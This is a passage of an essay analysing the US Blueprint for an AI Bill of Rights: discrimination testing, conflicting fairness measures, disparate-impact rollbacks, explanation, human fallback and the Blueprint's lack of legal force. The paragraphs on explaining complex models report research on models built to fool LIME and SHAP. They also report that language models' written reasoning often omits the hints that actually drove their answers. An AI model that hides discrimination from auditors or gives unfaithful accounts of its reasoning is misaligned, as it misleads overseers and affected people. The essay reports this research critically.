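- **Equity assessment.** Before building or buying a system, the people responsible should consider its data, the history behind the data, and which groups it could harm.
- **Representative data.** The data should reflect the communities where the system will operate, and someone should review it for the effects of past discrimination.
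- **Checks for proxies.** Developers should test whether any input is correlated with race, sex and so on. They should remove proxies or find substitutes, or at least keep them from having too much weight.
- **Accessibility.** Developers should design for people with disabilities and test the system with users before and after release.
- **Disparity testing and mitigation.** They should compare results across groups using many different measures. If they find a gap, they should try several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact, and reconsider using the system if they can't reduce the gap enough.
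- **Monitoring.** Whoever runs the system should repeat the tests after release, and more often for riskier systems.
- **Outside evaluation and public reporting.** Independent evaluators should be able to examine the system. An impact assessment in plain language should give the test results and any remaining disparities, and the public should be able to read it whenever possible.

In the health-care case, testing for disparities against patients' actual illness would have found the problem, and an early discussion of whether cost was a good measure of need might have too. Checking for proxies of race would have helped less, because the algorithm's makers had left out race and their worst error was in what they chose to predict. OSTP recognized this problem and warned that developers are prone to choosing a bad proxy when they can't directly observe what they want to predict.

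Checks for proxies are also the least practical item on the list. In a segregated country, home addresses, schools, job histories and names all correlate with race. A developer who removed every input correlated with race might have little left, and the German credit records show what can happen then. OSTP's fallback, that a proxy should not have "undue weight", is sensible but leaves the developer to decide how much weight is undue.

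Testing for racial disparities also requires data about race. OSTP wanted developers to store this data separately from the data the system uses, with privacy protections, and suggested testing on a sample where that makes sense. This is awkward for companies that avoid recording race in order to show that they don't consider it, but without this data they can't know whether they have the hospital's problem.

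### Fairness measures that conflict

Several of the measures in OSTP's "broad set of measures" sound like plain descriptions of fairness, but it is usually mathematically impossible for a system to satisfy all of them.

Suppose a court uses a program to flag defendants who are likely to commit another crime. Of the 100 defendants in group A, 50 will reoffend, and of the 100 in group B, 20 will. In both groups, the program flags 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

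| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The court could equalize the rates by wrongly flagging 16 people in group B instead of 4, which would raise the share of harmless people flagged there to 20%. But then only half the flags in group B would be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

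No cleverer program removes the conflict, short of one that never flags a harmless person. Let p be the share of a group that will reoffend, c the share of reoffenders whom the program catches, and v the share of flags that are right. Then

share of harmless people wrongly flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c.

If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved theorems of this kind in 2016, as did Alexandra Chouldechova, working independently.

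A judge may care most that a flag means the same thing for every defendant, while a harmless defendant in group A will care more about the 20%. Both ideas of fairness are reasonable, and the formula can't be used to decide between them. It also assumes that p is accurate, but courts usually know only who was arrested again, which depends partly on where the police patrol.

OSTP asked developers to measure several kinds of disparity, document them and justify going ahead, without choosing one measure or requiring them all to be equal. This is consistent with the mathematical finding that the measures generally can't all be equal at once. But the Blueprint sets no threshold for an acceptable disparity, and almost every system that deals with unequal groups will have some disparity to report, so the dispute returns to which disparities are "unjustified".

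### Should unequal outcomes count as discrimination?

The argument for counting unequal effects as discrimination is that intent is often hard to prove and sometimes absent. The hospital's algorithm could pass over Black patients without anyone there disliking them, and they lost the same help as if someone had. A law that covered only intentional discrimination would be hard to apply to the cost algorithm, at least until someone learned of the effect and kept using it. This matters more for software than for human managers because a program has no motives to investigate.

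Critics of disparate-impact liability argue on moral grounds that discrimination means treating a person worse because of race or sex, and that a fair rule can have unequal results where groups differ for other reasons. They also make the practical argument that employers who fear lawsuits over their statistics will start to hire by race. The Justice Department relied on this argument in an opinion of 9 June 2026, which Mondaq's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* summarises. The department concluded that imposing liability for disparate effects alone is unconstitutional, though statistics may still serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. The U.S. Department of Education similarly complained that the rules had in effect required schools to "engage in racial balancing".

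The Education Department also claimed that demographic data alone could establish a violation. In employment law, at least, that omits the second step of the legal test, in which the employer can defend the practice. But the practical argument still holds, because proving that a test predicts job performance costs money and may fail, while a manager can quietly reach a ratio of 0.8 while spending nothing. *Ricci* shows that public employers do sometimes react this way, and the repair method shows how easily a well-meaning engineer could do the same.

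The health-care case is good evidence against the claim that reducing an unequal impact requires treating people differently by race. The remedy was to predict illness instead of cost, using the same rule for every patient. The researchers needed data on race to find the fault, but the hospital doesn't need it to decide who gets help. Employers and hospitals can reduce an unequal impact this way wherever a better target or a more relevant test exists. Where neither exists, they have to choose between accuracy and equal results, and people will disagree about that choice for reasons that more data can't resolve.

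### The 2025 order and its effects

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", according to Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact regulations*. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the order's effect on each rule has depended on the rule's legal source.

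The order has had the most effect under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in programmes that get federal money. Agencies had banned unequal effects under Title VI through their own regulations, which they could withdraw. The Justice Department withdrew its ban in December 2025, and the Transportation, Labor and Education Departments followed in June and July 2026. The Education Department did not ask for public comment first, and 60 civil rights and education groups protested. Private individuals have been unable to sue under these regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court decision. If the agencies no longer enforce the ban, a family that objects to a school's software has to prove intentional discrimination or look for a state law that applies.

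Employment is different because Congress put disparate impact into Title VII, the same Act's title on jobs, so workers can still sue. But the EEOC told its investigators in September 2025 to close all pending disparate-impact charges, as Hunton's *Disparate Impact in Name Only* reports. On 28 October 2026 its commissioners voted 2–1 to withdraw their guidance on criminal records in hiring, which had warned employers that blanket bans could have a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Duane Morris' *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026) notes that the withdrawal took effect at once.

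The EEOC may withdraw the four-fifths rule. On 16 October 2026 it sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, and National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* says these will probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact. The EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. The Justice Department's June opinion would also make lawsuits harder to win if courts accepted it, which they don't have to do. Under the opinion, common methods such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related unless workers proved otherwise.

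According to Hunton, federal agencies still use data on unequal outcomes to build cases against universities for intentional discrimination. An unequal result can therefore still start an investigation, but the government must now argue that the discrimination was intentional.

The data needed to measure discrimination in hiring may become harder to get. For nearly 60 years, private employers with at least 100 workers have reported their staff by race, sex and type of job. The EEOC did not open the filing system in 2026, and in November it sent the White House a final rule to abolish these reports. The agency estimated that they cost employers about $273 million a year, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). A separate proposal, not yet open for comment, would end the duty to keep data on selection by race and sex. Some states have their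 own reporting rules. Elsewhere, a rejected applicant who suspects a hiring program of discrimination may be unable to find out how many men and women applied. Without those figures, nobody can calculate even a simple ratio of selection rates, such as 0.6.

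## Working systems, privacy, explanation and human fallback

The Blueprint's other four principles protect people whatever group they belong to. A benefits program that makes the same mistakes about everybody doesn't discriminate, but people can still lose money they need, and they may never learn why or reach anyone who can correct the mistake.

### Safe and effective systems

The first principle begins, "You should be protected from unsafe or ineffective systems." A system is effective if it does its intended job, and safe if it doesn't endanger people, including those who never chose to use it. Software can be one without the other. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy gave the example of apps that turn ordinary photographs of people, mostly women, into fake nudes. These apps do more harm when they work better.

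OSTP also cited a commercial program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The program raised an alert in 6,971, but only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight patients to find one case. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases. An ineffective program like this becomes unsafe if staff relax when there is no alert or get so many false alerts that they ignore a real one.

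OSTP expects developers to consult experts and the people the system will affect before building it, and to reconsider the design in light of their concerns. They should then test it under conditions as close as possible to real use, together with the staff who will act on its output. The system may need testing again before it is used in a new hospital or office. After release, whoever runs it should keep measuring how often its predictions are right, rather than rely only on staff impressions. Researchers, journalists and inspectors should be able to examine the full system, and a company shouldn't be able to cut off their access without a good, verified reason.

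OSTP wanted testing to allow for the possibility of not using the system at all. To make that a real option, it wanted the person responsible to be senior enough to withdraw a system promptly.

Developers should also be able to say why each item of data is relevant, and a past correlation with the outcome isn't enough on its own. OSTP accepted a "reasonable expectation of usefulness" as an alternative to proof of cause, and most developers could probably claim one. Without that alternative, the rule could be demanding for machine learning, which works by finding correlations.

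Critics of such rules can point out that testing delays systems that may be better than what people have now. Even the sepsis program had some benefit. Wong and colleagues found that it flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 alerts. A hospital might reasonably consider that worthwhile.

OSTP's answer was to compare a system with the procedure it would replace, using existing human performance as the minimum. This is the right comparison, because it allows an agency to use an imperfect program if it makes fewer mistakes than the staff do. But an agency that never counted its clerks' errors can't show that its software makes fewer. OSTP also argued that strict car safety rules had not stopped manufacturers from innovating, but car regulators can count crashes, and there is no similar count of wrongly refused benefits.

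### Data privacy

The third principle relies on "built-in protections" against abusive data practices, because OSTP thought the usual method of having people click to accept long terms was inadequate. A system should collect only the data its task strictly requires and delete it on a fixed schedule, even if the user never opens the privacy settings.

Consent should justify collecting data only where people can meaningfully give it. OSTP wanted each request to cover a specific use, period and organisation, with a new request if any of these changed. As far as possible, people should be able to refuse without suffering for it. By this standard, somebody who must agree to a face scan or go without benefits has hardly consented. People should also be able to withdraw consent and have their data removed, including from machine-learning models trained on it. That can be expensive because the model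 may have to be retrained.

OSTP wanted more protection in what it called sensitive domains, such as health, work, education, criminal justice and personal finance, and for all data about children. It said organisations should use such data only for functions strictly necessary in that domain, unless people agree to more, and should not sell it. An ethics review might forbid a use even if the person has consented. Data also counts as sensitive if someone can infer sensitive facts from it, which covers a great deal of ordinary shopping and location data. One department store worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her advertisements for baby products, which is how her father found out.

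The limits on surveillance are less clear. In its summary of the principle, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ruled out continuous surveillance in education, work and housing, and elsewhere if it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities. The equivalent list in the Technical Companion includes workplaces, public educational institutions and public accommodations (businesses open to everyone, such as hotels and shops), but not housing. OSTP also didn't define "continuous". The Blueprint treats the cameras that marked delivery drivers down for other people's driving as a problem of accuracy. But if the cameras filmed throughout a shift, the privacy principle would seem to forbid them even if they judged every driver correctly.

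In one of OSTP's privacy cases, machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night sent records of their use to patients' insurers, which might then refuse to pay for the device. Patients didn't know that anyone except their doctor could see the records. This breaks the rule on specific consent, but it is harder to say whether it breaks the rule on necessary functions, because the word "necessary" is open to interpretation. An insurer could argue that it needs to know whether a patient uses a device before paying for it. A patient could reply that the device was for treatment and that the insurer needs only a prescription.

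Limits on reusing data can also make harm harder to discover. The researchers who found racial bias in the hospital algorithm used patients' records for a purpose the patients had probably never thought of. OSTP allowed for this by permitting a new use after a fresh assessment of the privacy risks and with suitable safeguards, which may include asking for consent again. This suits medical research, where ethics boards already make such assessments. Companies that want to train new products on old customer records will like it less. Because of this protection, some useful products will cost more or never appear.

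### Notice and explanation

Under the fourth principle, people should understand "how and why" an automated system contributes to an outcome, even when it supplies only part of the decision. A public notice should describe the system in plain language and identify who designed it and who uses it. An explanation should come with the decision or soon after.

OSTP set three conditions for a good explanation. It has to be valid, meaning it accurately reflects the factors that led to the decision. It has to be useful to the person receiving it, so a patient and a doctor may need different explanations of the same result. It also has to suit the level of risk. In high-risk settings such as criminal justice, OSTP wanted developers to use only fully transparent models, whose behaviour they can explain in advance. In other settings, an explanation produced after the decision may be enough.

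### The Idaho benefits formula

OSTP illustrated this principle with a benefits system that "changed its criteria invisibly". The system was in Idaho, where Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in an institution. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), described the procedure in Senate testimony two months after Venkatasubramanian's. Each year an assessor completes two assessments for each person and enters the results into an automated system, which converts them into a "budget", normally the most money that the person can spend on support that year.

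In July 2011 Idaho changed the weights, variables and constant in its budget formula, according to a case summary from the legal research site Midpage. Many people's budgets fell, and the notices gave only the new amount. The plaintiffs complained of cuts as large as 42%, Courthouse News reported. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*.

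An invented example shows why the amount alone is useless. Suppose the old formula was

budget = $10,000 + $4,000 × A + $2,500 × B,

where A measures how much help a person needs with daily tasks and B how much supervision. Someone with A = 5 and B = 4 gets $40,000. The state then lowers the constant to $8,000 and the weight on A to $3,000, which reduces the budget to $33,000. The assessor also types A = 3 by mistake, and the budget falls to $27,000. A letter that says "$27,000" gives this person nothing to contest. With the formula and the two scores, they can see at once that the typing error cost them $6,000, and they can ask for a correction. They can also see that the other $7,000 comes from a change in policy, which they would have to challenge in another way.

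The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, began in 2012, although some later press accounts say 2015. According to the ACLU, it came to represent about 4,000 people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho found that the notices made it very difficult for people to work out why their budgets had fallen and left them unable to challenge the cuts effectively. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued on appeal that calculating a lower budget did not by itself entitle anyone to a hearing. The appeals court nevertheless upheld the order blocking the cuts. The ACLU valued the restored assistance at about $30 million a year.

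In March 2016 the district court went further and held that the state "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

The lawsuit exposed the faults in the formula. Both OSTP and Venkatasubramanian cite Stanley's (2017) interview with Eppink in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. Eppink said that the state had thrown out about two thirds of its historical records because of data-entry errors and figures that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest. The state's own tests had also shown differences between regions that nobody could explain. Eppink was the plaintiffs' lawyer and therefore not neutral, but the court agreed with him about the notices and the unfairness of the method.

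A settlement that won preliminary approval in October 2016 promised clearer notices, copies of assessment records and information about appeals, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. The dispute continued, and in September 2023 the court again refused to let the state keep its decision procedures secret. By then the dispute included an assessment owned by AAIDD, a professional association. Twenty other states and the District of Columbia used the same assessment, according to Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023). The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* covers this later history, including the court's 2024 appointment of a special master, an outside expert who assists a judge.

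OSTP also used an Idaho law as one of its models of good practice. The 2019 law opened the records behind pretrial risk assessments to public inspection and barred anyone from using trade secrecy to withhold them from a criminal defendant. This gave defendants a clear statutory right to see how a program had scored them. At the time, disabled Idaho residents were still in court over much the same right.

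The Idaho case is excellent evidence that people need notice and reasons. But it has little bearing on whether anyone can explain a complex model, because the state's formula was simple. Venkatasubramanian cited the case in his testimony as an example of AI so opaque that nobody can detect its errors, but the opacity came from the state's secrecy.

### Explaining complex models

Even in the invented example, there is more than one valid way to divide the $13,000 fall in the budget between the policy change and the typing error. If the calculation applies the policy change first, the policy accounts for $7,000 and the error for $6,000. If it applies the error first, under the old weights, the error accounts for $8,000 and the policy for $5,000. A popular method called SHAP averages over all possible orders, which here gives $6,000 for the policy and $7,000 for the error. Averaging is a reasonable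 convention rather than the only correct answer, and in a model with hundreds of inputs the user can't check it by hand.

Developers can also design a model to fool explanation tools. SHAP and a similar method called LIME produce explanations by running a model on many artificial variations of a case. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against realistic applicants but not against the artificial ones, so the explanations hid the discrimination. A regulator therefore can't accept such an explanation merely because a standard tool produced it.

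Language models introduce another difficulty because they can write fluent explanations of their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such explanations in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by putting hints into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these percentages may be out of date. A benefits office would still face the same problem, because a plausible explanation isn't evidence that the stated reasons determined the result.

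Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it to explain itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. The researchers said their technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work is impressive as science, but it could not yet support a right of appeal.

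These results support OSTP's preference for transparent models in high-risk settings. Cynthia Rudin had argued for the same policy in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She pointed out that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consists of meaningful items such as age or number of past arrests. Most decisions about benefits and bail use this kind of data.

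The argument is weaker for medical scans or long documents, where complex models are often much better. A patient might sensibly prefer an accurate diagnosis that nobody can fully explain to a less accurate one with reasons. OSTP responded to such objections by saying that complexity makes explanations harder but also more important, and that developers shouldn't use it as a "pretext" for giving none. It cited the federal consumer finance regulator, which had told lenders that applicants have the same right to specific reasons even if the lender doesn't understand its own algorithm.

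That reply doesn't show that a valid explanation exists in every case. OSTP's broad definition of an explanation helps more, because it includes anything that gives the recipient enough understanding for the purpose. Somebody who wants to appeal rarely needs a full account of a model. They need to know which facts about them it used and whether a correction would change the result. An agency can test a correction by changing the wrong fact and running the model again, however complex the model is. This would work for a typing error, but it wouldn't tell a scientist why the model works or a court whether it is fair.

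### Human alternatives and fallback

Under the fifth principle, people can opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" before anything has gone wrong, and human fallback is available to those who have encountered an error or want to appeal.

OSTP said that when opting out is appropriate depends on reasonable expectations in the context, with attention to accessibility and to especially harmful effects. But expectations change. Few people now expect a person to operate a lift. If every benefits office replaced its counter with a website, claimants might no longer reasonably expect a counter in ten years, and agencies would have narrowed the right to opt out by ignoring it. OSTP's attention to harm may prevent the worst of this, but to make the right dependable, a legislature would have to name the services that must keep a human option.

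The expectations for fallback are more definite. Fallback should be easy to find, no more burdensome than the automated route, and quick enough to be useful. In urgent cases it should be immediate, as when a building manager opens a door after the card reader fails. If a reviewer overturns a decision, the organisation has to correct it in every part of the system and undo its consequences. In sensitive domains, a person should consider any high-risk decision before it takes effect. OSTP also wanted organisations to publish average and maximum waiting times.

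Venkatasubramanian gave the Senate an example where this fallback was missing. To get government benefits, people had to use a private company's identity check, which relied partly on facial recognition. He said it failed especially for people with darker skin, and that those it rejected often waited "hours and hours on hold" for a human operator. He didn't name the company, but the article he cited is about ID.me. He gave no failure rates, so we can't tell from his testimony how much worse the system was for one group than another. OSTP described a related case in Colorado, where applicants for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to prove their identity and had no human alternative readily available.

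Claimants could in theory reach a person at the identity-checking company, which might have satisfied a rule that only required a human option. But someone who has just lost a job may be unable to pay the rent by the time anyone answers, so the expectations about speed and staffing matter as much as the right to reach a person.

Agencies had a serious reason for checking identities. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that fraud in unemployment insurance during the pandemic totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion. Thieves can also use a human alternative to the face scan, and operators cost money. But the alternative need not be a weaker check. In February 2022 the federal tax agency let taxpayers prove their identity in a live video interview without facial recognition. An agency that hires enough operators does give up part of what it hoped to save through automation.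 But speakers at OSTP's panel on social welfare warned that such automated systems can reduce the burden on agencies by increasing it for the people who use them.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Human review is worthwhile only if reviewers notice mistakes. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%, a smaller but still large drop.

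Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate, and for a time a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. The workers could compare the score with the caller's account and other records. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the cases may have contributed.

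Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments across many tasks in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them, and that the policies make bad systems look acceptable because an official is nominally in charge.

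Green's objection is a serious problem for the expectation that a person should consider every high-risk decision. A tired official who approves 200 recommendations a day may sign each one without considering it. OSTP knew of the problem and asked for regular training against automation bias and for tests of the people and the software together. It is uncertain whether training helps enough, given how badly even very experienced radiologists did.

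The objection applies less to appeals. In most of these studies, a person sees the machine's suggestion while judging a case, and no one argues the other side. In an appeal, the claimant says something is wrong and can bring a payslip or a doctor's letter to prove it. The reviewer is then more like the hotline workers, who had independent information. The reviewer also needs the authority to act. OSTP described a patient who couldn't get pain medication because hospital software had confused her history with her dog's. She discovered the reason herself, but her doctors were afraid to override the system.

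Even a mediocre reviewer would have caught many of the false fraud accusations made by an unemployment system in Michigan. OSTP described how the system's accusations led to the seizure of wages and tax refunds without any human review. When the state later checked 22,427 accusations that the system had made on its own, it found that 93% were wrong.

### One rejected claim

Suppose a warehouse worker called Dana loses her job and applies for unemployment benefits. The state's website compares her face with the photo on her driving licence and fails to match them. A fraud-detection program then finds that her former employer spelled her surname differently, and rejects the claim.

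The first principle calls for proper testing, which should have shown that the program treats spelling mistakes as fraud. The second calls for disparity testing, which should have revealed whether the face check fails more often for people who look like Dana. The third gives her the right to see and correct the employer's record, and limits what else the state can feed into the program, such as her location history from a data broker. Under the fourth, the rejection letter should state that a program compared two records and that the surnames differed. Under the fifth, she should be able to prove her identity to a person instead of a camera, and a reviewer should be able to approve her claim and clear the fraud flag so that it doesn't block her next application too.

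OSTP called the principles an "overlapping set of backstops", and several of them deal with the misspelling in Dana's case. But they depend on each other. Dana can't correct a record she doesn't know about, and a reviewer can do little for her if she never learns that she can appeal. Suppose that testing, notice and human review each work half the time. If any one of them could fix the error alone, only one error in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) would get past all three. Notice fixes nothing by itself, though, so when testing fails, Dana needs both notice and review to work, which happens one time in four. Three errors in eight (0.5 × 0.75) therefore survive.

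## What a non-binding bill of rights can do

Dana could not sue the state for breaking the Blueprint's principles, because they are not law. Her lawyer would have to find another rule that the state had broken, and her chances would depend on what kind of rule it was.

### From the Constitution to a white paper

A constitutional right is the strongest kind, because courts can strike down a statute that violates it and amending the Constitution takes the agreement of three quarters of the states. But most constitutional rights protect people only from the government. The disabled residents of Idaho could rely on their right to due process because the state had cut their budgets, but that right doesn't help someone who gets no explanation from a private bank.

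That person needs other kinds of law, all of which exist for credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute from the 1970s, entitles applicants to the reasons for a refusal and lets them sue lenders who violate the Act. A regulation under the Act specifies what the lender's letter must contain. The regulation is also binding if it stays within the statute, but an agency can change it without Congress, usually after asking for public comments.

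Agency guidance is weaker than a regulation. In guidance, a regulator explains how it reads existing rules but creates no new duty. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to explain why they refused a loan, even if an AI system made the decision. A court can reject the bureau's reading, and the bureau can withdraw its guidance more easily than it could repeal a regulation.

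Guidance can have more force inside the government. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) describes two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which carries out the president's policies for running federal agencies. Both require agencies to stop using a high-impact AI system that lacks certain minimum safeguards, unless a senior official grants a waiver.

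A white paper is weaker than a statute, a regulation or agency guidance. The Blueprint's principle of notice and explanation covers far more decisions than federal credit law does, but a company can't be sued or fined for ignoring it. OSTP could only try to persuade people, including those who write the other three.

### The legal notice

OSTP stated in a legal notice at the front of the Blueprint that the document is non-binding and is not US government policy. It doesn't change existing law or direct how that law is interpreted. Neither the public nor federal agencies have to comply with it, and it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government. A company that follows the five principles could still break the law, since OSTP warned that existing statutes may require something else.

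The notice also says that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including law enforcement, national security and intelligence work. This adds almost nothing legally, because the document binds nobody. But OSTP also said that telling people about a system may be inappropriate where it would reveal police sources or methods, and it referred defence and intelligence agencies to their own AI principles. In Lawfare's *The AI Bill of Rights Makes Uneven Progress on Algorithmic Protections*, Alex Engler called the principles "especially nonbinding to law enforcement."

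Some secrecy is reasonable, since police can't warn a suspect that software is going through his bank records. That justifies delaying notice during an investigation, but it doesn't justify using software that nobody has tested or that fails more often for one race. A police department that doesn't want to follow the Technical Companion's stricter expectations for criminal justice can point to the Blueprint's legal notice.

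### The reception in October 2022

On the day the Blueprint was released, Common Dreams (2022) reported that Khari Johnson, a senior writer at WIRED, had called it "toothless against Big Tech." He objected that it was aimed at the federal government and left out the large technology companies. Gizmodo's *Biden's 'AI Bill of Rights' Sounds Nice, But That's About It* complained that there was no meaningful way to enforce it. Kate Kaye's headline at Protocol, a technology news site, criticized the White House for not making specific recommendations for AI rules.

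Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that the Blueprint's intended audience was broader than the federal government. But he agreed that it had no legal force and said it was perfectly reasonable to call it "not enough". OSTP doesn't make laws or regulations, he said, and nobody there had ever meant the Blueprint to be either.

Kaye's complaint is right about rules, but it would be wrong if applied to recommendations in general, because the Technical Companion contains many specific ones, some as detailed as publishing how long people wait for a human reviewer. However, OSTP didn't say which agency should turn which recommendation into a rule, or by when.

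Even people who liked the contents criticized the title. Engler, who thought the Blueprint a "responsible and reasoned path forward", told Hendrix that it was probably a "communications error" to call it an AI Bill of Rights and then publish a long advisory document. Fred Morstatter, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, welcomed the attention to biased algorithms but told dot.LA that the title was "grandiose", since the document isn't a law. ReNika Moore of the ACLU defended the comparison, saying that the original Bill of Rights protects people from the government and that they now need one that protects them from faulty and discriminatory AI.

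Moore makes a good argument for having such rights, but the Blueprint doesn't provide them. Someone who hears of an AI Bill of Rights on the news could easily conclude that they are already entitled to a human reviewer. The word "Blueprint" is there to prevent this, but people tend to drop it. Even Friedler, who helped write the document, shortens the name to "AI Bill of Rights" in her article with Selbst. But the Blueprint works only by persuasion, so it needs attention, and a paper called "Recommended Practices for Automated Systems" would probably have attracted much less.

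Venkatasubramanian defended the Blueprint mainly as a start. If OSTP had aimed for one comprehensive law like the EU's, he said, "this might never have happened." He wanted agencies to use the principles in their guidance, state legislators to put them into bills, and advocates to campaign for them. Some advocates also saw the Blueprint as a start. Within a week, two staff members of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had published an opinion piece saying the White House could build on it "today" (EPIC, *The White House can build on its AI Bill of Rights blueprint*, 2022).

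He was right to be pessimistic about Congress. Engler mentioned a federal privacy bill that might still pass before the end of 2022, but it didn't. OSTP could not have chosen a statute over a white paper. The realistic alternative was for President Biden to sign an executive order at the same time, telling agencies to apply the principles to their own systems. Biden signed a broad order on AI a year later. The complaint that the Blueprint had no force is therefore fair against the White House as a whole, at least for the government's own software, but not against OSTP.

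Engler thought a statement of values from the White House was worth having even without legal force. He said the first Trump administration had put a lot of effort into AI policy but had never broadly set out what algorithms could do to civil liberties. He sympathised with people who were tired of AI ethics statements, but said one from the White House was "fundamentally different" from a thousand others.

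### Leaving the rules to the agencies

Engler responded to the critics in Lawfare, arguing that OSTP's work "was never going to have teeth" and that enforceable rules would have to come from the agencies responsible for each sector. He preferred this to one set of rules for everything, and his main example was house prices.

Programs that estimate the value of a house make larger errors in mostly Black neighbourhoods, which can cost the owners money when they sell or borrow. The Department of Housing and Urban Development led a plan to deal with unfair valuations, which called for regulation of the programs but also covered human appraisers, including how they enter the profession and get a licence. A general law on AI would have dealt only with the programs. Engler also expected agencies to work harder on problems they had chosen themselves, especially when outside groups were pressing them,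 as fair-housing groups had in this case. An agency that takes on one problem at a time can also hire data scientists and learn as it goes. He contrasted this with the EU, which was trying to write fairly consistent rules for everything from lifts to mortgage approvals, and whose regulators might suddenly have to supervise a whole sector.

The disadvantage is that some sectors get no rules at all. Engler found several gaps in the agency projects announced with the Blueprint:

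- **Higher education.** No project dealt with the algorithms that help determine what many students pay for college.
- **Insurance.** He saw no clear plan for software used in life and car insurance. American insurance is mostly a matter for the states, so a federal agency might not have been able to do much.
- **Law enforcement.** No agency announced standards for police use of AI, and nobody from law enforcement spoke at the launch.
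- **Surveillance at work.** The Labor Department's only project concerned the surveillance of workers who were trying to form a union.

Venkatasubramanian called the gap in law enforcement "enormous and somewhat disconcerting" in his interview with Hendrix, because police agencies may not want to discuss their software with the public. This is the weak point of his argument, because although agencies work harder on problems they choose, they can also leave a problem alone, and the police have more reason than most to do so.

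Agencies' responses to an earlier request suggested that they might do little. In December 2020 the Office of Management and Budget asked them to report how their existing powers applied to AI. Several large departments, including Education, Labor and Justice, didn't answer. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no relevant authority, although it had regulated air-quality models since 1978. Only the Department of Health and Human Services gave a useful answer, listing 12 statutes it could apply to AI.

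Even a willing agency may lack the power to act. Engler pointed out that the EEOC can enforce discrimination law against an employer that uses HireVue's hiring software, but not against HireVue itself. If a hundred employers use the same faulty product, the EEOC has to deal with the employers instead of the company that could fix it. Venkatasubramanian replied that the Labor Department can set conditions for companies with federal contracts. That helps those companies' employees, but Congress would have to change the law to help employees elsewhere.

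### Objections from business

The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, said the Blueprint "could handcuff America's ability to compete on the global stage," according to WRAL TechWire. It wanted voluntary frameworks instead. The objection is strange, since the Blueprint is itself voluntary, and hard to reconcile with Johnson's view that it was toothless.

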